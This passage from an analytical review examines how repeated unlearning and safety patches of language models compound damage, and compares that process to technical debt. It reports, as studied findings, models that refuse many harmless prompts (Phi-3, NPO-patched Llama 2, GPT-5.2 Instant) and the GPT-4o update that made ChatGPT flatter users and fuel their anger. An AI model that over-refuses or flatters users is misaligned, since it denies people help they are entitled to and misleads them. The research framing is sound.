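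This is good evidence of compounding damage. Each group serves as its own control, so the result can't be due to harder groups coming later. However, the utility score that Wuerkaixi and colleagues use for TOFU may exaggerate the acceleration, because it is a harmonic mean of several measures and stays close to the lowest. Suppose a model scores 50% on two tests, and each request takes ten points off the second test only. The harmonic mean falls by 5.6 points after the first request, then by 6.9, 8.9 and 11.9, even though the damage is additive. Separate results for each measure would show how much this matters.

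The next table gives the utility scores, in per cent, for Phi-1.5, a small model. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the original answers. ALKN is the method that Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose. The last column shows how much the model's answers about the fifth group still overlapped with the true answers after the final request. The overlap was 98% at the start, and about 35% counts as sufficient forgetting.

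| Method | Start | 1 request | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overlap, fifth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain set | 52.4 | 47.7 | 44.3 | 34.9 | 22.5 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| NPO, retain set | 52.4 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 32.3 |
| DPO, retain set | 52.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 37.7 |
| Task vector | 52.4 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 32.5 | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| ALKN | 52.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 33.1 |

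The number of points lost per request with NPO rose from about 4 to more than 12, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after every request to prevent a collapse. With DPO and task vectors, the losses shrank towards the end. The falling learning rate may partly explain this, but the damage evidently does not always accelerate.

Steady losses would also add up over a long series of requests. Suppose each request removes 3% of the remaining performance. After 20 requests, the model has 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of its original performance. This isn't compounding damage, because the twentieth request removes only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first.

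NPO did worse than that pattern. Its five requests successively reduced the remaining score by 8%, 7%, 15%, 19% and 40%. If each had reduced it by 8%, the final score would have been about 35% instead of 18.4%.

### Overshooting a partly forgotten target

Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute the acceleration to overshooting, in which a removal is applied at full strength to a target that earlier removals have already weakened. They illustrate this with gradient ascent on a logistic model, which assigns some probability p to each example's correct label. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p. If removing similar data has already lowered an example's p from 0.9 to 0.6, then 1 − p has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, so the first step of removing that example moves the weights four times as far.

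Their proposition concerns two sets of n examples that resemble each other pair by pair and have the same labels. It compares removing the second set after the first with removing it from the original model, using T steps in both cases:

change after an earlier removal > change without one + TC√n

Here C is a positive constant, and the change is measured by how far the model's scores for the examples move.

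The direction of this result is right, but the extra change can't keep growing in proportion to T. The push from an example is at most 1, so once p is close to zero in both runs, the pushes are about equal and the gap stops widening.

The proposition also doesn't fully explain the experiment. It compares removals with equal numbers of steps, so a developer could avoid the extra change by stopping earlier. The experiment compared removals with equal amounts of forgetting, and the later ones still did more harm. One possible reason is that answer overlap is too coarse to detect all the overshooting. Another is that general performance falls faster once the weights are far from their original values, whatever the developer is trying to remove.

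Overshooting should do the most harm when successive requests are similar, while distance from the original weights should matter for any request. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested the effect of similarity by alternating news articles with Harry Potter books. Moving from news to Harry Potter did less harm than removing one Harry Potter book after another. When the third request returned to news, the older methods again lost a lot of performance. This fits the overshooting account, but the third request also came later in the sequence, so distance from the original weights could also explain the loss. A better test would remove the same target after either a similar or an unrelated removal, with the first removal changing the weights by the same amount in both cases.

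It is also uncertain whether unlearning itself weakened the later targets. Ren and colleagues point out in their survey that models in TOFU and MUSE learn the relevant material through fine-tuning shortly before the test, and that other training can easily make a model forget such material. Training on unrelated text for the same number of steps would show how much of the later targets the model forgets without unlearning.

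### Adjusting each removal to what is left

Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN) builds on the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model on the unwanted text and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. If the model has already partly forgotten the text, the copy has more to relearn, so the subtracted change is larger even though a smaller one would be enough.

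ALKN therefore multiplies each token's training error by

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − 1)))

where p is the probability the model gave the token before this removal, and s is 10 in the experiments. A token with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.27, while one with p = 0.5 gets only 0.007. Text that the model has half forgotten barely affects the new change.

Two other parts of ALKN limit changes to the weights. A mask lets all the weights change at the start of a removal but only 30% by the end. It favours weights for which the forgetting and retention objectives agree, and avoids those that earlier requests changed heavily. ALKN also uses a lower learning rate for the heavily changed weights.

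All three parts of the method helped in the test on Phi-1.5. The final utility score was 45.3% with the full method, 38.9% without the mask, 37.7% without the lower learning rate and 33.5% without the token weights. The version without the token weights also forgot more than necessary, as the overshooting explanation predicts.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues say that ALKN retains over 95% of a model's utility, but their scores for Phi-1.5 on TOFU give a figure of about 87%. The losses were larger when they removed three Harry Potter books from Llama 2. The model's score on a general sentence-completion test fell from 76.4% to 56.2%, about 74% of the original. Still, both versions of NPO with a retain set scored zero on the same test.

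### Earlier tests with successive requests

Lee and colleagues had already tested a series of removals in 2024. They divided 3.3 million tokens of news into four parts and removed them one after another, using gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both with a retain set. As requests accumulated, the model tended to get markedly worse at answering questions about the articles it should have kept. They did not remove each part from a fresh model, so the test shows a cumulative loss but not whether it compounds. The test also provides little evidence about the versions without a retain set, because a single request of this size could make the model lose everything.

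Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, made Llama 2 forget science questions one subject at a time, starting with biology, then physics, chemistry and economics. They tracked its accuracy on two other question sets, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. Two methods caused a sharp drop after the first subject. With two others, PO and SOPO, accuracy fell more slowly, but the total loss after the fourth subject reached 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA. PO and SOPO both train the model to give random answers or refusals in place of the original answers, but they optimise the weights differently.

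The two tests are more related to the removed material than they seem. OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and one of its questions asks whether poison would harm a tree, a robot, a house or a car. Successfully removing a model's knowledge of biology might well cause it to get this question wrong. All three question sets are also multiple-choice, so training a model to choose random answers to science questions could affect how it answers the others.

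SOPO did much less harm when Gao and colleagues used it to remove a model's knowledge of TOFU's invented authors in three requests. Accuracy on questions about real authors was 89.0% before any removal, 85.3% after the first request and 86.7% after the third. Accuracy on general facts also stayed nearly constant, at 83.7% and then 84.2%. The method still removed the targeted knowledge, as accuracy on the final set of removed questions fell from 85.3% to 34.5%. Repeated requests therefore do not always cause losses as large as those in the science test.

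The method proposed by Gao and colleagues trains a small add-on to suppress the unwanted answers and a detector that increases the add-on's effect when an input resembles removed material. It does not change the original weights, so, as with GRACE, they still contain everything the add-on suppresses. After the same three TOFU requests, accuracy was 88.8% on questions about real authors and 15.5% on the removed questions. Results were weaker on a task of classifying what a user wanted, where the model still classified 40.6% of the removed examples correctly after three requests.

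Methods that change the weights depend heavily on the retain set. When Gao and colleagues cut it to 5% of its original size, or about 250 examples, all the methods they compared lost much of their accuracy on science questions the model was supposed to remain able to answer.

### A larger retain set

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, repeated the four-request MUSE test with a much larger retain set. Klochkov used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, instead of the benchmark's own retained articles, and drew a new sample at every training step. The test compared NPO with a penalty for changing the model's predictions and mean teacher, which penalises differences from a reference copy that slowly follows the model. Both methods preserved utility well over the four requests.

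Since ordinary NPO also did well, the retain set probably matters more than the new algorithm. But Lee and colleagues did not specify when they stopped training on each request, so Klochkov had to choose a number of steps. Some of the improvement could come from training for fewer steps than they did.

Klochkov's results for a single removal show another problem. The table gives scores in per cent. The model in the second row never saw the removed articles, so its score on them is the target for unlearning.

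| Model | Questions on retained articles | Questions on removed articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 55.2 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| Never trained on the removed articles | 55.0 | 33.1 | not given |
| NPO | 50.1 | 51.1 | 39.1 |
| Mean teacher | 50.8 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Mean teacher, longer run | 51.3 | 24.8 | 19.5 |

NPO stopped the model from reciting the removed articles, but the model could still answer many questions about them. The version of mean teacher that Klochkov also used for the four-request sequence removed more of this knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by nine points. A longer run reached the target but lowered the MMLU score to below chance. The benchmark measures utility by the score on retained articles, which hardly differed between the three. Klochkov reports only utility for the four-request sequence, so a similar loss of general knowledge could have gone unnoticed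 there.

Much of this loss was reversible. Klochkov fine-tuned a model that had undergone mean-teacher unlearning, using general instructions that were unlikely to mention the news articles. MMLU rose from 33.2% to 40.8%, but the score on the removed articles also rose, from 40.2% to 58.1%. Because both scores recovered, the removal had probably made the model worse at answering questions without erasing much of what it knew about the articles.

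## Repeated safety patches and their effect on earlier fixes

In Klochkov's test, fine-tuning on general instructions brought back much of the knowledge that an earlier patch had suppressed. Later changes can undo a safety patch in the same way.

A new safety patch can have three unwanted effects. It can reduce general ability, as fact edits do. It can bring back behaviour that an earlier patch had corrected. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. Each effect needs its own test, because one can hide another. On a test of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and a model that can no longer write sensible text may score almost as high.

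### Three fixes in a learned prefix

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, patch a model by putting a learned prefix in front of its input. The prefix consists of 50 vectors that take the place of ordinary tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The researchers first train the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it favour those answers over its own.

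On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, a single prefix cut Llama 2's toxic rate from 92.5% to 18.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%. Aya 23, a multilingual model, had a larger drop in its toxic rate, from 88.3% to 1.7%, but also a larger drop in its MMLU score, from 49.4% to 44.0%.

Arif and colleagues then patched Llama 2 for toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests, in that order. They compared three ways of combining the fixes. Sequential training adjusts the same prefix of 50 vectors for every fix. Stacking freezes each finished prefix and adds another 50 vectors for the next fix. Averaging trains a separate prefix for each fix and takes the mean of their values. Some versions used replay, which mixes examples from earlier fixes into the training for a new one.

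The bias score in the table measures explicitly gendered language, and lower is better. The last column gives the percentage of 77 harmful requests that the model handled safely.

| Prefix | Toxic rate (%) | Bias score | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.66 | 10 |
| Toxicity only | 43 | 0.70 | not given |
| Toxicity, then bias, no replay | 58 | 0.09 | not given |
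| Toxicity, then bias, with replay | 58 | 0.03 | not given |
| Toxicity and bias, stacked with replay | 83 | 0.15 | not given |
| All three, sequential | 85 | 0.18 | 94 |
| All three, stacked | 93 | 0.22 | 100 |
| All three, averaged | 99 | 0.56 | 8 |

The sequential prefix handled harmful requests well by the end, but it lost most of its first fix. The toxicity prefix had lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points, and only 15 points of that reduction remained after all three fixes. The rate probably counts a prompt as failed if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so a rate of 85% doesn't mean that most of the model's output was toxic. Average maximum toxicity, which uses the worst continuation for each prompt, followed a similar pattern, falling from 0.84 to 0.41 with the toxicity prefix and rising back to 0.71 after all three fixes.

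Arif and colleagues conclude that forgetting compounds over the sequence of fixes. The bias fix raised the toxic rate by 15 points, and the fix for harmful requests raised it by another 27. But the fix for harmful requests might have done just as much harm without the bias fix before it. Training a toxicity prefix on harmful requests, with no bias fix in between, would show whether the damage compounds or only adds up. Arif and colleagues also tested the fixes in only one order.

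Replay did not protect the toxicity fix in the test with two fixes, where the toxic rate was 58% with or without it. It improved the bias score and lowered perplexity on the toxicity prompts from 15.5 to 7.5. For the sequence of three fixes, Arif and colleagues describe versions with and without replay, but they report only one sequential result and don't say which version produced it.

### Interference without changes to the weights

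The base model's weights never changed in these experiments, so removing the prefix would restore the original model exactly. Norm growth and damage to important directions in the weights therefore can't explain why the toxicity fix stopped working.

In the stacked version, the numbers in the toxicity prefix didn't change either, so the fix must have failed because the vectors added later changed how the model responded to it. A shortage of space is also an unlikely cause, since the stacked version had three times as many vectors as the sequential one and still forgot more. Keeping an old patch intact therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. This result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that developers can cover several risks by simply joining prefixes together.

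The experiment provides much less evidence about the other two unwanted effects. It included no harmless requests, so the stacked version's perfect score on harmful ones could partly reflect excessive refusal. Arif and colleagues measured MMLU after single patches, but during the sequence they checked general quality only with perplexity. On harmful requests, perplexity rose from 3.6 to 10.3 with the sequential prefix, and they interpret this rise as lower quality. The averaged prefix had the lowest perplexity, 3.3, and the worst safety score, so the rise may only mean that refusals are less predictable than compliant answers.

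A patch can look safe because it has degraded the model's output. A prefix trained only against bias reduced the toxic rate to zero, but Arif and colleagues attribute this to a sharp decline in the quality of the text. The bias figures also need some caution, because the paper's two different measures of bias have identical values in every sequential and stacked result, which suggests a reporting error.

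### Pairing each safety patch with its opposite

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, got better results with a method that does change the weights. SafePatching makes two copies of a model and trains them in opposite directions on the same harmful answers. Gradient ascent makes one copy less likely to give such answers. Ordinary training makes the other copy more likely to give them, which removes its tendency to refuse. The method then adds part of each change to the original weights θ:

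θ_new = θ + (αP_safe + βP_open) / p

Here P_safe and P_open are the weight changes in the two copies, and α and β set their strengths. The method keeps only a share p of each change (30% in the experiments) and divides by p to make up for what it drops. It favours weights that matter a lot for one goal but not the other, and chooses the rest of those it keeps at random.

The two changes have opposite effects. In the chat version of Llama 2, jailbreaks (attacks designed to get around refusals) succeeded 24% of the time before patching. With only P_open, they succeeded 81% of the time, and the model refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts. With only P_safe, jailbreak success fell to 11%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8% to 10.7%. The full method reduced jailbreak success to 7.25% and refusals of harmless prompts to 3.3%. However, the paper's more detailed results give 7.6% for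 the same refusal test, which would be almost no improvement on the original 8%.

For the repeated test, Zhao and colleagues patched the same model in three steps, using harmful requests about drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation about ethics, law and safety. Each step used 1,000 training examples from its own category and none from earlier ones. The table gives averages over the three steps. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations from 1 to 10.

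| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 24.8 | 8.0 | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1 | 27.1 | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 3.8 | 18.5 | 3.95 |
| NPO | 0 | 99.5 | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.4 | 4.3 | 5.99 |

NPO did best on harmful requests, but the model refused almost everything, a problem that testing only harmful requests would miss. The two versions of gradient ascent also had low rates of harmful answers, but they badly damaged conversation quality. The retain set used in all three methods did not prevent the damage, which resembles the losses in sequential unlearning. SafePatching left more harmful answers than the others but avoided both the excessive refusals and the damage to conversation quality.

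The averages can't show whether later steps undid earlier fixes. Rates of 2%, 8% and 15% would average about the same as a steady 8.4%. A chart in the paper shows the individual steps, but only for SafePatching and the version of gradient ascent with mismatched answers. Zhao and colleagues also didn't apply each patch to a fresh model, so their test can't show whether the damage was additive or compounding.

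SafePatching may have had an easier task than the learned prefix. All three of its steps dealt with harmful requests, which a model should usually refuse, so training on one category could reinforce the others. Toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests require different kinds of behaviour. Applying both methods to the same sequence of fixes would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

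A patch can also be trained in advance to cope with changes to the model. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) consider services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can remove its safety training. They simulate harmful fine-tuning and train one patch to restore refusals at many points during it. The provider then adds this patch to each customer's version. In versions of Llama 3.1 trained on harmful data, the patch raised the share of safe responses to 100%, from between 10% and 18%. In versions trained on ordinary tasks, accuracy stayed within half a point of the level without the patch. These tests cover only a single patch applied last, so they don't show whether it would survive further training.

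### Microsoft's break-fix rounds

Microsoft used repeated rounds of safety training to prepare its Phi-3 models, which have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model, and used safety and quality tests to choose candidates for release. A separate team then tried to make these candidates produce harmful content, and its findings determined what data to add for the next round.

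The developers mixed all their safety data with ordinary preference data during training, which would have worked like replay if each round kept the data from earlier rounds. They also tested every saved version of a model for general quality and safety, so they should have been able to detect a loss of ability or the return of an old fault.

The published results compare the models only before and after several rounds. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average, which is good evidence that the whole process worked but doesn't show whether any round undid part of an earlier one. The team that attacked the models wrote the test prompts, and its findings also guided the training, so the reduction may be smaller for new kinds of attack.

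The final models refused many harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0 | 23.2 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemma, 7B | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 81.5 | 2.4 |

Microsoft attributes these results to a trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. But Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones, so many of Phi-3-medium's refusals of harmless prompts were avoidable. The results don't show whether repeated rounds of patching caused these refusals, because Microsoft gives no scores for the intermediate versions.

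### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Outside researchers can't inspect a commercial model's weights, but they can compare its answers before and after an update. A lower score after the update doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability, as an early dispute over one such comparison shows.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The results seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 was getting worse.

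The programming result came mostly from formatting. The June version put extra marks around its code, which stopped it from running as submitted. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, up from 52% in March, so the model had become better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to supply only code.

The result for prime numbers was more disputed. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely read reply, pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The reply tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On this evidence, the model's default guess had changed but its mathematical ability had not.

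The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from a revised version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a large drop. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The reply used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. The March version could often recognise these easier composites when it wrote out its reasoning, even if it guessed on hard ones.

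The June version usually skipped the reasoning, although the prompt asked for it. The average response shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without a request for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage depended on working through the problem. People using the original prompt did get worse results in June, but this doesn't establish that the model had lost the underlying ability. To test that, the researchers would have needed a prompt that made the June version reason again.

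The same update also made GPT-4 refuse more often. It gave direct answers to 5% of sensitive questions, down from 21%, and a popular jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time, down from 78%. But it also answered only 22.1% of questions from public opinion surveys, down from 97.6%, often because it now declined to give personal opinions. That drop may have been deliberate, so it isn't clear evidence of excessive refusal. Still, one update can change both a model's safety and its willingness to answer ordinary questions.

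According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most measures had improved. The company didn't release enough information to trace any of the changes to a particular patch.

### Changes that passed separately and failed together

OpenAI gave much more detail about an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

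The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

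Several changes could together alter a model's behaviour even if none would do so alone. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 2 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 3 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher. The effects only add up, but the model's behaviour switches when their total exceeds 5 points.

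The failure also fits the definition of hidden damage. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did a small user trial. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were positive. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI combined the changes in a single GPT-4o update meant to improve helpfulness and personality. The failure is evidence that testing each change separately isn't enough, but not that damage builds up over successive patches. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't connect the failure to any of the earlier ones.

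### Safety scores over later updates

OpenAI's later reports allow a partial comparison over several updates. On October 3, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of responses that did not break the company's rules rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in those involving emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

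These gains probably overstate the improvement for typical users. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the earlier model's score. The new model also did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate (how often the model made up an answer) rose from 49% to 52%. Sampling error for differences like these is about one point, so the decline is unlikely to be pure chance. The report doesn't include a test of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

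The next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost a small part of the October fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports slightly worse results than in October on mental health, emotional dependence, sexual content and violent content, though all were better than in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* gives the scores for emotional dependence as 68.8% in August, 98.6% in October and 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant. The August and October scores differ from those in the earlier report, so OpenAI probably changed the test.

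On these figures, the new version lost about a seventh of the improvement, and failures on this test nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early measurements from real use also suggested that it handled emotional dependence worse but mental health slightly better, though OpenAI had low confidence in both results. Resistance to jailbreaks clearly improved, so the update didn't weaken safety in every area.

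OpenAI tried to correct excessive refusal in a later update, GPT-5.3 Instant. The company acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused safe questions, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT New GPT-5.3 Instant Model Aims to Improve “Everyday Usability”*. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats. The table uses figures from OpenAI's system card for the new model. It shows the percentage of responses from three successive versions that did not break the rules on disallowed content.

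| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 65.6 | 83.2 | 92.1 |
| Self-harm | 87.4 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Sexual content | 93.0 | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| Hate | 95.9 | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| Graphic violence | 88.9 | 85.2 | 78.1 |

Scores fell in four of these six categories when OpenAI tried to reduce refusals, which is consistent with a trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. But the score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose by almost nine points in the same update, so the model didn't simply become more permissive.

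Scores for sexual content and graphic violence fell in both updates, with failures rising from 7.0% to 13.4% for sexual content and from 11.1% to 21.9% for graphic violence. Three versions are too few to establish a trend, and the scores don't identify the cause. OpenAI may have chosen to allow more in some categories while the test still applied a stricter standard. Still, the scores show that safety gains don't always last from one version to the next.

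Providers may change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Developers who build on such a model therefore need to repeat safety tests even when the name stays the same.

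### Where each update starts

A developer can train the next update from the patched weights or go back to an earlier version and apply all the fixes again. Damage to the weights can accumulate only when updates start from the patched weights. When the fixes are reapplied to an earlier version, an old fix can still disappear if its training examples are missing or a new training goal outweighs it.

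SafePatching's repeated test was designed to build each patch on the last. Much less information is available about released models. Microsoft reports that it "gradually fine-tuned" the Phi-3 models over several rounds, which suggests that each round started from the previous round's weights, but it doesn't confirm this.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o failure suggests that the company repeats post-training for each major update instead of continually patching the released model. It describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model, and each major update as involving new post-training, but it doesn't confirm that any particular update was made this way. OpenAI's reports on the October 2025 update and GPT-5.1 Instant don't disclose the starting weights either.

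The partial loss of the October fix has at least two possible explanations. Further training may have weakened a fix already present in the weights, or OpenAI may have started from weights without the fix and taught it less thoroughly the second time. Outside readers can't tell which happened unless OpenAI discloses which weights it started from and whether it reused the October training data.

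## Whether repeated patching resembles software technical debt

Weakened fixes and accumulated damage can make a model harder to maintain, much as technical debt does to software. How well the comparison fits depends on what problems a patch causes, who has to deal with them and whether the developer can undo the damage.

### Cunningham's debt

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, the programmer Ward Cunningham (1992) described a program for managing short-term investments. His small team had grown it from a prototype instead of planning it in detail, and had rewritten the mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, all time spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest.

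In Cunningham's comparison, the principal is the rewrite that the team has put off, and doing the rewrite repays it. The interest is the extra time that later changes take because the code is hard to understand. Cunningham's report doesn't use the word "principal" or the phrase "technical debt". Code can carry a lot of debt and still have no bugs, since Cunningham says that immature code may work well and satisfy the customer. The danger is that too much immature code eventually brings development to a standstill.

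Other writers have since widened the idea. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in a computing magazine, points out that the debt is not limited to first-time code. *Technical Debt*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, warns that the debt doesn't really behave like a financial loan. Neglecting a program's design speeds up delivery for only a few weeks, after which the team works more slowly than if it had done the work properly.

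### Corrections stacked on corrections

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning at Google. They argue that treating quick successes with machine learning as free is dangerous, because the systems are often very expensive to maintain. One reason is a principle they call CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how the model uses all the others. The same goes for changes to the training settings or the choice of data.

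Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades. When a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, the quickest solution is a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. The team may then build a third model on top of the second. Each correction depends on the errors of the model beneath it, so improving one model can make the whole system worse. They call this an improvement deadlock, and recommend either training the original model to handle both cases or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

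Their examples come from systems with many parts rather than from edits to a single model's weights, but sequential edits can depend on one another in the same way. Suppose a layer has one output, which starts at zero for every key, and C is the identity matrix. Two edits are meant to raise the output to 1, the first for the key (1, 0) and the second for the key (0.6, 0.8). The first edit sets the weights to (1, 0). Because the keys overlap, this also raises the second key's output to 0.6, so the second edit adds only the remaining 0.4, by changing the weights by (0.24, 0.32). If the developer later withdraws the first edit by subtracting (1, 0), the second key's output falls to 0.4, and the second edit no longer works.

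CACE ("changing anything changes everything") is too strong a description of edits, though. Hu and colleagues found almost no overlap between most pairs of facts, so a typical edit barely changes most other facts.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that repeated patching builds up technical debt needs four premises:

1. A patch is cheaper now than a proper repair.
2. Part of the patch's cost is hidden.
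3. That cost makes later patches more expensive.
4. The developer can repay it.

If all four are true, developers should follow Cunningham's policy of patching quickly and consolidating soon afterward. If patches don't make later ones harder or more damaging, developers can decide on each one separately. If developers can't undo the damage, it is more like wear on a machine than debt.

### Whether a patch is really cheaper

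A ROME edit takes about two seconds, far less than retraining a language model. With a small image classifier, researchers can compare a patch directly with full retraining. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) trained a classifier on 50,000 images and then made it forget 10% of them. They call retraining for every removal request impractical. Their patch instead fine-tunes the model on slightly altered copies of the images to be forgotten, copies that the model already mislabels. A classifier retrained without the forgotten images was 94.3% accurate on new images. The patched classifier was slightly less accurate, at 93.5%, or 91.7% if the patch could not use the rest of the training images.

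A patch saves effort only if it works, and the usual tests overstate how often edits do. *The Mirage of Model Editing* tested single edits on questions the models had originally answered wrongly. Average success was about 96% by the usual measures but 38.9% when the model had to write its own answer to an ordinary prompt. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average was 40.5% for a form of fine-tuning and 9.3% for the other methods. A developer would have to fix many of these faults again.

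Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In one test on Llama 3, ROME's success rate was 95.4% when the tester cut off each answer at the correct length, and 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. The edited model often gave the right answer first, then repeated itself or added something false.

A fairer objection is that one proper repair can correct many faults. If retraining costs as much as 1,000 patches, it is cheaper once there are more than 1,000 faults to fix. The premise that patching is cheaper is therefore safest for a few urgent faults. It also assumes that a proper repair exists. A programmer usually knows what the rewritten code should do, but retraining a language model may not remove a fault.

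### How much of the cost is hidden

Anand's experiments provide good evidence of hidden damage, since edits that left MMLU scores almost unchanged made models much worse at choosing between memory and documents. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, which tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression (which makes a model cheaper to run). Reversing the order of MEMIT and Wanda, a compression method that sets less important weights to zero, changed edit success by 24 percentage points but had almost no effect on MMLU.

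Hidden damage from patches doesn't fully fit Cunningham's idea of technical debt. His team knew that its first version needed a rewrite and chose to postpone the work. A developer who doesn't know that a patch has done damage hasn't chosen to take on debt. Hidden damage is closer to the debt that Sculley and colleagues describe, which teams don't notice and which they say "compounds silently".

Better tests can reveal some of these problems, but complete testing is difficult because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of patches. Twenty patches form 190 pairs, before counting larger combinations. Software has the same difficulty. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Tests also cover only the failures that someone has thought to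 look for. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, didn't cover sycophancy.

### Comparing a sequence with the sum of its parts

The third premise is the most important because without it, repeated patching has no equivalent of the interest on technical debt. A developer can test it by applying a series of patches to one model, then comparing the damage with the total damage from applying each of the same patches to a fresh copy of the original model.

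Let S₀ be the original model's score on a benchmark, S_i its score after patch i alone, and S_all its score after all n patches in sequence. The two quantities to compare are

loss in sequence = S₀ − S_all

sum of separate losses = (S₀ − S₁) + (S₀ − S₂) + … + (S₀ − S_n)

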